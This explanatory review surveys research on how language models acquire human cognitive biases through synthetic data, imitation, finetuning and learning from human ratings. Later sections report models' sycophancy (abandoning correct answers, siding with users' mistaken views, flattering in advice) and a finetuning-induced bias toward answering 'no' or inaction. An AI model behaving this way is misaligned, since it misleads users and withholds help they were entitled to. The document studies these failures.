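Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* that this strengthens the tendencies those models already have. In their mathematical account, each generation starts with the same prior, learns from its predecessor's examples, selects the most probable rule, and generates examples for its successor. Because those examples reflect only the rule the predecessor selected, they add no new information about the world, while the prior pushes every generation in the same direction.

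Ren and colleagues prove that such a chain eventually settles on a rule at a peak of the prior, typically one more probable than its near alternatives. That rule takes over completely, whereas in Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, where learners sample their rules, a favoured rule becomes only as common as the prior makes it. If each generation also rejects rules that fail a check, the chain settles on a peak among the rules that pass. The proof assumes Bayesian learners with identical priors, and real models fit that assumption only roughly.

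In one experiment, models saw lists of objects and whether a light was on, and had to work out which objects switched it on. The researchers named one object "screen" and added an irrelevant sentence about turning off the screen after the experiment. This made models more likely to say that the screen did not switch on the light. The eight starting examples fitted that rule and an alternative equally well.

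When a version of GPT-3.5 only imitated its own earlier output, its final rules explained an average of 4.8 of the eight examples. When the model could revise each rule after a program tested it against the examples, the average rose to 7.7. But the share of chains that ended with the suggested answer about the screen also rose, from 70% to 80%. The test could not remove this preference because the preferred rule passed it. Ren and colleagues considered the preference useful and wanted to strengthen it, but a harmful bias that passed the test could survive in the same way.

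They also had models invent acronyms, using their previous acronyms as examples. In chains that started with four common words among 20 acronyms, about 94% of the final acronyms were common words. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that were not common words, the figure was 25%.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the comparison with cultural transmission by changing the weights of two models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety in models trained on the output of earlier models. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers finetuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Every generation therefore started from the same model but trained on different text.

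The experiment compared three filters: one kept all the passages, one kept a random 70%, and one kept the 70% that a larger model scored highest. The larger model scored each passage on how well it supported answers to questions, whether it was consistent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

The main score measured how closely similarity in form tracks similarity in meaning. "Anna handed a key to her uncle" and "The nurse handed a form to the patient" describe similar events with the same sentence pattern, so a language with many such pairs scores highly. In LLaMA-2's unfiltered text, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. It ended at 0.33 with the random filter and stayed high only with the quality filter, at 0.48. Mistral's scores followed the same pattern.

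The early rise is a problem for Ren and colleagues' theory, which predicts that a bias only gets stronger. Guo and colleagues explain the rise by two pressures on a language, which must be easy to learn but also useful for communication. Copying alone favours what is easy to learn, which at first makes the language more regular but later erases distinctions that readers need.

Human learners show a similar loss. *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people passed on an invented language with words for 27 meanings. The paper reports that within ten generations of plain copying, only two to five distinct words remained. When the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning before each new person learned the language, about 16 remained.

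Guo and colleagues' experiment measured the structure of language in two models from 2023, not biases of judgement, but it does show that copying tends to lose rare forms. By generation 10, sentence patterns in the rarest quarter had kept 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rare irregular verb forms disappeared early, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by generation 3, while "went" mostly survived. A correct but uncommon way of reasoning about probability might disappear in the same way, but the experiment did not measure this.

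Preventing collapse may not prevent a bias from growing. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) found that GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, leaned further to the political right with each generation of such training. The lean still grew under remedies that reduced collapse, and different groups of the model's artificial neurons seemed to cause the two problems.

### When imitation removes errors

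Imitation can also produce a model that outperforms everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next character in records of online chess games. They gave the models no reward for good moves and no rules of the game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The first two reached ratings of around 1,500, well above any player in their data, but the third did not outperform the best players in its data.

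The gain depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable output. At the ordinary setting of 1, a perfect imitator plays each move as often as the players did. Its expected result in any position is the average of theirs, so it cannot beat the best of them overall, as Zhang and colleagues prove. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted. Lowering the temperature helped most in a small number of positions, probably those where individual players make serious but different mistakes.

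Such a vote works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose that 40% of authors answer a question correctly and the other 60% are divided equally among three wrong answers. A model that samples answers in proportion to how often they appear in the text is right 40% of the time. A model that always gives the most common answer is always right, because each wrong answer has only 20%. If the 60% all made the same mistake, the second model would always be wrong, even though just as many authors would know the answer.

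A cognitive bias is systematic by definition, so a vote among people who share it leaves it in place. The same applies to numerical estimates. If everyone's estimate is off by a shared amount b, plus an independent personal error with variance σ², the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of:

b² + σ²/n

With a shared bias of b = 10 and individual errors with a standard deviation of σ = 30, one person's expected squared error is 1,000. Averaging 100 people reduces it to 109, but adding more people can never bring it below 100. A real example is Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, which moved the median estimate by 20 points even though a median already reduces the influence of individual errors.

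Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the third chess model. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player who makes random mistakes. In the positions they could compare, the higher-rated group's moves varied less, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. They describe the whole effect as "just denoising of errors" and report no evidence that it produces solutions beyond those of human experts.

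*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with invented facts. The researchers created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, then finetuned GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' false beliefs were independent, so the right answer was usually more common than any particular wrong one.

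Abreu and colleagues point out that people without expertise often share misconceptions, so this kind of vote can fail. They argue that a model can still do better than its sources if people write more about what they understand. A lawyer is more likely than a cryptographer to comment on a point of law, so most of the text on that point may be right even if most people are not. In their simulations, a model trained on data from many such specialists could be highly accurate even though each knew only a small fraction of the facts.

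An imitative model could avoid some biases more easily than others. Most people get the cab problem, a textbook test of base-rate neglect, wrong, but much of the writing about it comes from people explaining the correct answer. In contrast, all kinds of people write about whether a stranger is trustworthy or how long a project will take, and few of them will be thinking about base rates. The model could therefore learn the right answer to the textbook problem and still repeat the usual mistake in everyday cases.

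## Which human biases do models show, and at which stage of training do they arise?

GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model before ChatGPT, gave roughly the right answer to the textbook cab problem. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave it 12 classic psychology problems. It answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. For example, it got the Linda problem wrong and gave the tempting wrong answer to all three puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test. One of these puzzles asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. The answer is 5 minutes, but many people say 100.

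Small changes to the problems led GPT-3 to give very different answers. When asked the probability that the cab in the accident was black, GPT-3 said 20%, although the cab problem mentions only green and blue cabs. In Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7 and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose A and 4, although only A and 7 can prove the rule wrong. GPT-3 chose A and 7, but when Binz and Schulz listed the cards in a different order, it chose A and K.

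Binz and Schulz warned that GPT-3's training data might have included these problems. Memorization could explain the model's human-like mistakes as well as its correct answers, since texts about a famous problem usually describe both.

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, avoided the famous wordings by having assistants write 150 new puzzles in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test and 50 questions with a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. In one puzzle, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more. GPT-3 answered that the rice cooker costs $160, but it costs $80.

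A late version of GPT-3 answered 10.5% of the 200 questions correctly, compared with 79.5% for ChatGPT and 97% for GPT-4. The earliest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. As models grew, they began to make the tempting mistakes that people make, and these mistakes later became rarer. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) reported in the journal version, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, that ChatGPT and GPT-4 stayed accurate even when they could not write out their reasoning. OpenAI had published too little about how it trained these models for anyone outside the company to say what caused the improvement.

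*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) reports that most of the mistakes models made on tests of cognitive bias were not the usual human mistakes. GPT-3.5 made human-like mistakes most often, but in only 21.7% of cases.

### Thirty biases in twenty models

Malberg and colleagues replaced the famous puzzles with decisions that managers might face. They used GPT-4o to generate 200 scenarios across 25 industries and wrote a paired test for each of 30 biases. With five variations for each combination of scenario and bias, they had 30,000 tests, which they gave to 20 models available in 2024. Every bias appeared in at least some of the models.

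Information bias, the tendency to seek information that cannot affect the decision, was the strongest bias on average, scoring 0.54 on a scale from −1 to +1. In-group bias, the framing effect and survivorship bias (learning from successes while ignoring failures) each averaged 0.41, and anchoring averaged 0.39. The models showed the strong reverse of two human biases. They preferred change, averaging −0.42 for status quo bias, the tendency people have to prefer things as they are. They also scored −0.69 for the disposition effect, which leads human investors to sell rising assets too early and keep falling ones too long.

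The average over all biases and models was 0.13, but this describes few of them well. Conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little given new evidence, averaged 0.03, but Phi-3.5 scored 0.60 and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored −0.44. Confirmation bias averaged 0.15, though most models scored close to zero and a few scored about 0.7. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.69, while a smaller and a larger one scored 0.02 and 0.03. Malberg and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size or general ability and the overall strength of its biases.

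The direction of a bias can also depend on how experimenters test it. Jhang notes that models preferred the status quo in John Horton's experiments, but not in Malberg and colleagues'. Jhang adds that prompts in this research often combine calling an option the current one, selecting it in advance, and implying that somebody recommends it.

### Models released since 2025

Newer models make some classic mistakes less often than people do. Jhang cites an experiment in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements showed the error in the Linda problem, compared with 58.5% of people's.

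Other biases appear to have reversed in newer models. Kraishan tested six biases in seven models released in 2025 or later. Anchoring ran in the human direction, but four of the other five biases ran in the opposite direction in every model. The evidence for a reversal is strongest for framing, because all 20 of the older models that Malberg and colleagues tested scored in the human direction. Training may have caused the change, but the tests also differed. Kraishan used only five questions per bias, so an unusual set could shift the average.

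The biases a model shows can also depend on the language of the prompt. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On questions about word frequency, the models showed signs of the availability heuristic, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and the strength of the effect varied with the language. On Wason's selection task, only ChatGPT in Russian showed anything like confirmation bias, and in every other case the models were more accurate than people. The task is famous, so this accuracy may partly come from memorization.

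### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models on 16 questions, most of them from well-known psychology experiments. Human-like answers became more common in newer and larger models on the six questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay. They became less common on the ten questions about beliefs, including probabilities, the interpretation of evidence and confidence in one's own knowledge.

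For preferences, Bini and colleagues defined a rational answer by expected utility theory. A person following this theory works out the total wealth each option could lead to, assigns a utility (a measure of how good the outcome is for them) to each amount, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. For beliefs, they used Bayes' rule as the standard. They called an answer human-like if it was the irrational answer that most people give.

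In one preference question, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between gaining another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining another $1,000. In a second question, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both questions offer the same choice between $1,500 for certain and an equal chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first question and the gamble in the second.

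Bini and colleagues asked each of 12 models every question 100 times. They chose three models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta: a large one, a smaller one of the same generation, and an older one. The table shows how many of the 100 answers from each large model were human-like.

| Bias | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preferences** | | | | |
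| Avoiding risk with gains, seeking it with losses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Narrow framing (considering a choice in isolation) | 81 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ambiguity aversion (preferring known odds to unknown ones) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (impatience mainly about the near future) | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
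| **Beliefs** | | | | |
| Neglect of sample size, one question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Neglect of sample size, another question | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-rate neglect | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmation bias (Wason's task) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 57 | 0 | 100 |
| Overprecision (too much certainty about an answer) | 49 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overestimation of one's own performance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

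None of the four models gave the human-like answer to the remaining questions, which covered the weighting of small probabilities, a third case of sample size, the error in the Linda problem and the gambler's fallacy. A model that avoids the human-like answer can still be wrong. Claude 3 Opus never answered the base-rate question correctly, but only 10 of its 100 answers were the usual human mistake.

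The newer large models gave human-like answers 27 percentage points more often than the older models on preference questions and 33 points less often on belief questions. Compared with the smaller models of their own generation, they gave human-like answers 22 points more often on preference questions, though this difference could be due to chance, and 16 points less often on belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two.

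These comparisons use few questions. Asking the same question 100 times shows how consistent a model is, but not whether it would behave the same way on a different question about the same bias. Most of the model sizes are also unofficial estimates. For instance, Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either.

Memory could explain some of the progress on belief questions, because larger models tend to remember more. Bini and colleagues' forecasting task is harder to explain in this way. They showed six of the models charts of newly simulated numbers and asked for the next values. The numbers followed the rule:

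x(t) = μ + ρ x(t − 1) + random noise

Here μ is a constant, which they set to zero, and ρ is the persistence, or how much of one value carries over to the next. If ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast is 10. Someone who believes ρ is 0.6 will predict 30. People usually overestimate persistence, especially when it is low. The three smaller models also overestimated it, but the three large ones came close to the true value.

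The large models lost their advantage when they had to forecast five steps ahead instead of one, and overestimated persistence as people do. They made the same error on one-step forecasts after Bini and colleagues told them the form of the rule, although that information should have helped.

In another task, the models saw price charts for 1,000 stocks and decided how much to invest. Price movements that stand out visually influence human investors. They generally influenced the large models' investments more than the smaller models', which fits the pattern for preferences.

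Bini and colleagues suggest that learning from human ratings makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computation improve their beliefs. They did not test either explanation. The difference may also come partly from what people write. Text about probability often contains a correct solution, but a writer who dislikes unknown odds is expressing a preference and may see nothing to correct. Such a preference violates expected utility theory but is not a factual mistake, so human-like answers to the preference questions are weaker evidence of poor judgement than human-like answers to the belief questions.

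Bini and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases by changing the prompt. Telling models to think of themselves as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by about 4 percentage points. They then added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on choices under risk, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it described. On the three questions about those findings, the share of rational answers was 29 percentage points lower than with the simpler instruction.

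### What an earlier message does

Most bias tests begin a new conversation, but people often describe their own views before asking for advice. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, studied how such messages affect eight models from 2024. They took nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark and ran each paired test in three settings: with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a message in which the user showed one of the nine biases. Combining every bias in the message with every bias in the test produced 24,300 prompts.

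Even a neutral message increased the average size of the biases in seven of the eight models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 0.35 to 0.44. A biased message had a smaller effect than a neutral one in most models, and raised Llama-3.1-8B's average only to 0.40. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose average fell from 0.39 to 0.29 after a neutral message and to 0.33 after a biased one.

The effect depended much more on the bias under test than on the bias in the user's message. A biased message raised scores for the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take) in all eight models, whichever bias it showed. It lowered scores for the availability heuristic and the bandwagon effect (adopting a view because others hold it) compared with a neutral message. Anchoring and confirmation bias hardly changed. A message showing the bias under test had no more effect than one showing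 a different bias.

Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that models have learned to resist biases a user states openly, but that an optimistic schedule is too subtle to trigger this resistance. They did not test this explanation.

They ignored the sign of each score before averaging, so the direction of the changes is unclear. Random answers also score high on such a measure, so a rise from 0.35 to 0.44 could mean that the model became less consistent rather than more human-like. The planning fallacy is especially uncertain because its signed average in Malberg and colleagues' study was −0.02, which means it did not run in the human direction to begin with.

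### Swapping the finetuning data

These experiments all tested finished models, so they cannot show when the biases arose. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky compared three possible sources of bias: pretraining, the data for supervised finetuning, and chance. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose training data and methods are public. Developers originally finetuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks.

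Itzhak and colleagues first tested the effect of chance. Finetuning involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. They finetuned each model on its original kind of data three times, changing only the seed. To save computing power, they trained a relatively small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. They then measured 32 biases, including all 30 from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark.

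Some bias scores varied widely with the random seed used in finetuning. OLMo's status quo bias was −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 with the three seeds, while its accuracy on a general knowledge test stayed at about 45%. Scores averaged over the seeds were more stable, and they correlated with the scores of the developers' own finetuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Researchers who finetune a model only once could therefore mistake chance for an effect of the data.

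Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the datasets, finetuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. Including the earlier runs and the two developers' versions, they had 14 models to compare. If finetuning data determined the biases, models finetuned on the same data should have similar scores. If pretraining did, models with the same pretraining should have similar scores, whatever their finetuning data.

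They treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points. One way to judge a grouping is the silhouette score, which for each model is:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance to the other models in its own group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. The average over all models is close to 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

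| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Same finetuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping the models by pretraining separated their average scores for each bias better than chance would explain, but grouping them by finetuning data did not. In the scores for individual scenarios, finetuning data had a detectable effect, though still a smaller one than pretraining. A clustering algorithm given no information about training split the models into two groups that matched their pretraining almost entirely.

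The pattern also held for versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had finetuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. These developers updated all the models' weights, so the pattern does not seem to depend on the method that uses less compute.

Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of finetuning data, but it explained only part of the variation. Models with the same pretraining were on average about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and the silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlapped considerably. Itzhak and colleagues did not separate the effect of the pretraining text from that of architecture and size. That would have required pretraining the same model on different texts, which would have cost far more.

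Not all the biases were visible before finetuning. Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. In one test of it, pretrained OLMo scored 0.04 and pretrained T5 scored −0.03. After finetuning on either dataset, OLMo averaged about −0.2 and T5 about +0.1. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency that finetuning brings out. That would explain why the direction of the bias depended on the pretrained model, but they did not observe the tendency.

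The result may not extend to models with far more training after pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues' own finetuning was brief and entirely imitative, with no learning from human ratings and no verifier. *CogBias* treats biases that arise from training such as RLHF as a separate family, which an experiment without such training could not detect. Many current models also go through long reinforcement learning, which could change their biases more than finetuning on a few hundred thousand examples did.

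Kraishan's seven models came from four training pipelines, yet they all reversed the same four biases. Later training could have caused this, since human text would normally teach a model the human direction, but the cause need not have been reinforcement learning. OLMo moved in the non-human direction on belief bias after supervised finetuning alone. Identifying the cause would require testing the same model before and after each training stage.

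## Does learning from human ratings remove biases or add them?

Learning from human ratings goes beyond imitation because a model can earn reward for an answer that no person has written. People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have produced, so their ratings could correct errors the model learned from text. But the reward still depends on human judgement, and raters have biases too.

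### How a rater's mistake becomes a reward

The model that predicts raters' choices, called the reward model, gives each answer a number r. Developers usually fit these numbers with a formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(β(r_A − r_B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The parameter β measures how consistently raters choose the answer with the higher reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost never pick the worse answer. Developers usually give every comparison the same β, which treats raters' mistakes as random noise.

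Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use the Linda problem to illustrate how a reward model can learn a bias from its raters. Suppose that 75% of raters prefer "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" to "bank teller" (the percentage is invented). To predict those choices, the reward model needs β(r_feminist − r_teller) = ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. With β = 1, the wrong answer gets a reward 1.10 higher than the right one.

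When developers train the language model on these rewards, they usually add a penalty for moving far from its starting behaviour. If λ is the weight of the penalty, the best strategy multiplies the model's starting odds of giving the wrong answer by e^(1.10/λ). At λ = 1, the odds triple, so a model that began at 50% would be wrong 75% of the time, as often as the raters. At λ = 0.04, the value in Horter and colleagues' experiments, the odds are multiplied by more than 800 billion. Real training stops well before that point, but it still pushes the model towards always giving the majority's answer.

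If the raters instead understood the problem but made careless mistakes a quarter of the time, the right answer would have the 1.10 advantage, and training would make the model more reliable than any of them. Like the vote among chess players, learning from ratings removes scattered errors but strengthens shared ones.

### Models before and after tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained models with tuned versions on three biases, including belief bias and the decoy effect. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior option changes the choice between the other two. For example, suppose the choice is between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60. Adding a third phone, also rated 60 but priced at $438, makes the $350 phone look better.

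The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over a risky one that is worth more on average. Many people prefer a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair has the same prizes, with each probability divided by four.

The scores below show how much more often a model chose the bias-favoured option in the treated version than in the control. For belief bias, they show the change in correct answers when the believability of an argument's conclusion matches the argument's validity. A positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as people's.

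| Model | Decoy favours the dearer option | Decoy favours the cheaper option | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002, instruction-tuned | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003, also tuned on ratings | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
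| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral, pretrained | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Most bias scores rose after tuning, but Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct learned by imitation, from instructions paired with answers. Only the comparison between DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003 bears on learning from ratings. The certainty effect nearly tripled from the first to the second and belief bias grew slightly, but OpenAI did not publish enough about the two models to rule out other differences between them.

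The low scores of the pretrained models are also hard to interpret. GPT-3 almost always chose the last option in the decoy test, regardless of what it was, so the test could hardly detect a human-like bias. On the belief-bias task, the GPT-3 models became more biased as they became more accurate. GPT-4 did not follow this pattern in a separate comparison with one example in the prompt. Its certainty effect was 0.20, compared with 0.43 for DaVinci-003, and its belief bias was also slightly lower. But its decoy effect for more expensive options was larger, at 0.38 compared with 0.00 for DaVinci-003. OpenAI had both tuned GPT-4 on ratings and trained it on mathematics problems, so it is unknown what reduced the certainty effect and belief bias.

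### Moral advice

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than the same harm from doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to four chatbot models and a representative US sample of 285 people. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. For example, a model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave a meeting to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay in it.

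Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between opposite wordings. The models' yes-no bias ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

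To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the version finetuned as a chatbot had both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version finetuned on data from psychology experiments, had neither. The biases therefore came from finetuning for good chatbot behaviour, not from finetuning on human behaviour.

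Maier told Dolan that asking people to rate replies is not enough to detect such problems. A rater who compares two replies to one question cannot see that the model would also say "no" to the opposite question. Still, chatbot finetuning normally combines demonstrations with ratings, and the Llama comparison does not separate their effects.

Moral tests are also sensitive to presentation. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers. Nor do all chatbots favour inaction. When asked whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which kills one person to save several, GPT-4o said yes in 41.5% of 1,000 trials and o1-mini in 99.2%, according to *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*

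### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user instead of telling the truth, is the error most often blamed on human ratings, largely because of early work by Sharma and colleagues. They found it in all five assistants they tested, and found that both people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a truthful one.

Later measurements of the ratings themselves show a weaker preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user in three large sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public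 vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people from five countries.

If the replies differed only in agreeableness, the HH-RLHF figures would imply a reward advantage of ln(35.5/24.9), or about 0.35, for the more agreeable one under the preference formula with β = 1. Much of this preference is reasonable, since many users' claims are correct. Mistaken claims about moral or personal matters are more worrying. For these, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The effect of ratings on sycophancy therefore depends heavily on who rates and what they are asked to judge. Rewarding even justified agreement is risky, because a model may learn that agreeing earns reward whether or not the user is right.

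Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training, including preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The first test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when a user objected. The second measured how often it sided with a user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured excessive validation and indirectness in personal advice.

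| Test | Model | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
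| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Preference tuning raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. But it also made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 each more than five points less likely to abandon a correct answer, which is the clearest evidence here that such tuning can weaken a bias. Most of the sycophancy was already there after pretraining and finetuning on demonstrations.

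Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity that tracks sycophancy. Preferred replies activated it more than rejected ones in all three models, so the preference data did push towards agreement. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples, and the four datasets that activated the pattern most were all demonstration datasets.

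These results don't fully rule out human ratings as a source of sycophancy. Larger models that had already been tuned on human preferences wrote many of the demonstrations. If that tuning made the larger models sycophantic, the smaller models could have learned sycophancy by imitating them.

Sycophancy rates also vary with the test, the model and what the prompt says about the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that a user's wrong opinion changed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer on 32.8% of the multiple-choice questions that passed its screening. Pushback with no content changed the answer on 38.6%, so some apparent deference may be instability. The same pushback changed only 0.8% of Gemma-2-9B's answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate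 agreement by about 7 points.

### Raters who trust the model

Raters may also defer to the model they are supposed to check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the AI system was usually but not always right. They answered about 55% of questions correctly on their own and about 71% after talking to the system. The system alone scored 75%, so people would have done better by always accepting its answers.

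A second study gave 106 freelancers 48 such questions, each with an answer from GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The freelancers then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose during the research even when the answer was wrong, and this also happened in a group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. The research helped somewhat, because their confidence rose less when the answer was wrong than when it was right, but their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than GPT-4's.

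Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. Participants may have found support for one part of an answer and taken it as support for the whole. Some sources could also have misled people who had never seen GPT-4's answer. A separate group of ten people who worked without AI scored 73% on average, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study.

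Raters who behave this way make the same mistakes as the model. They would then reward a wrong answer because the model had already given it, like a checker in a transmission chain who shares the learner's error. Judges of debates between models face related problems.

### Giving doubtful ratings less weight

Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for comparisons in which a bias probably influenced the rater. Lowering it for every comparison would not help, because the reward model would just need a larger gap to explain the same choices. With β = 0.5, the gap in the Linda example would grow from 1.10 to 2.20. They instead set β separately for each comparison:

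β = sigmoid(k(θ − D))

Here D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's choice reflects a bias, θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply β falls. The main experiment used θ = 0.40 and k = 30.

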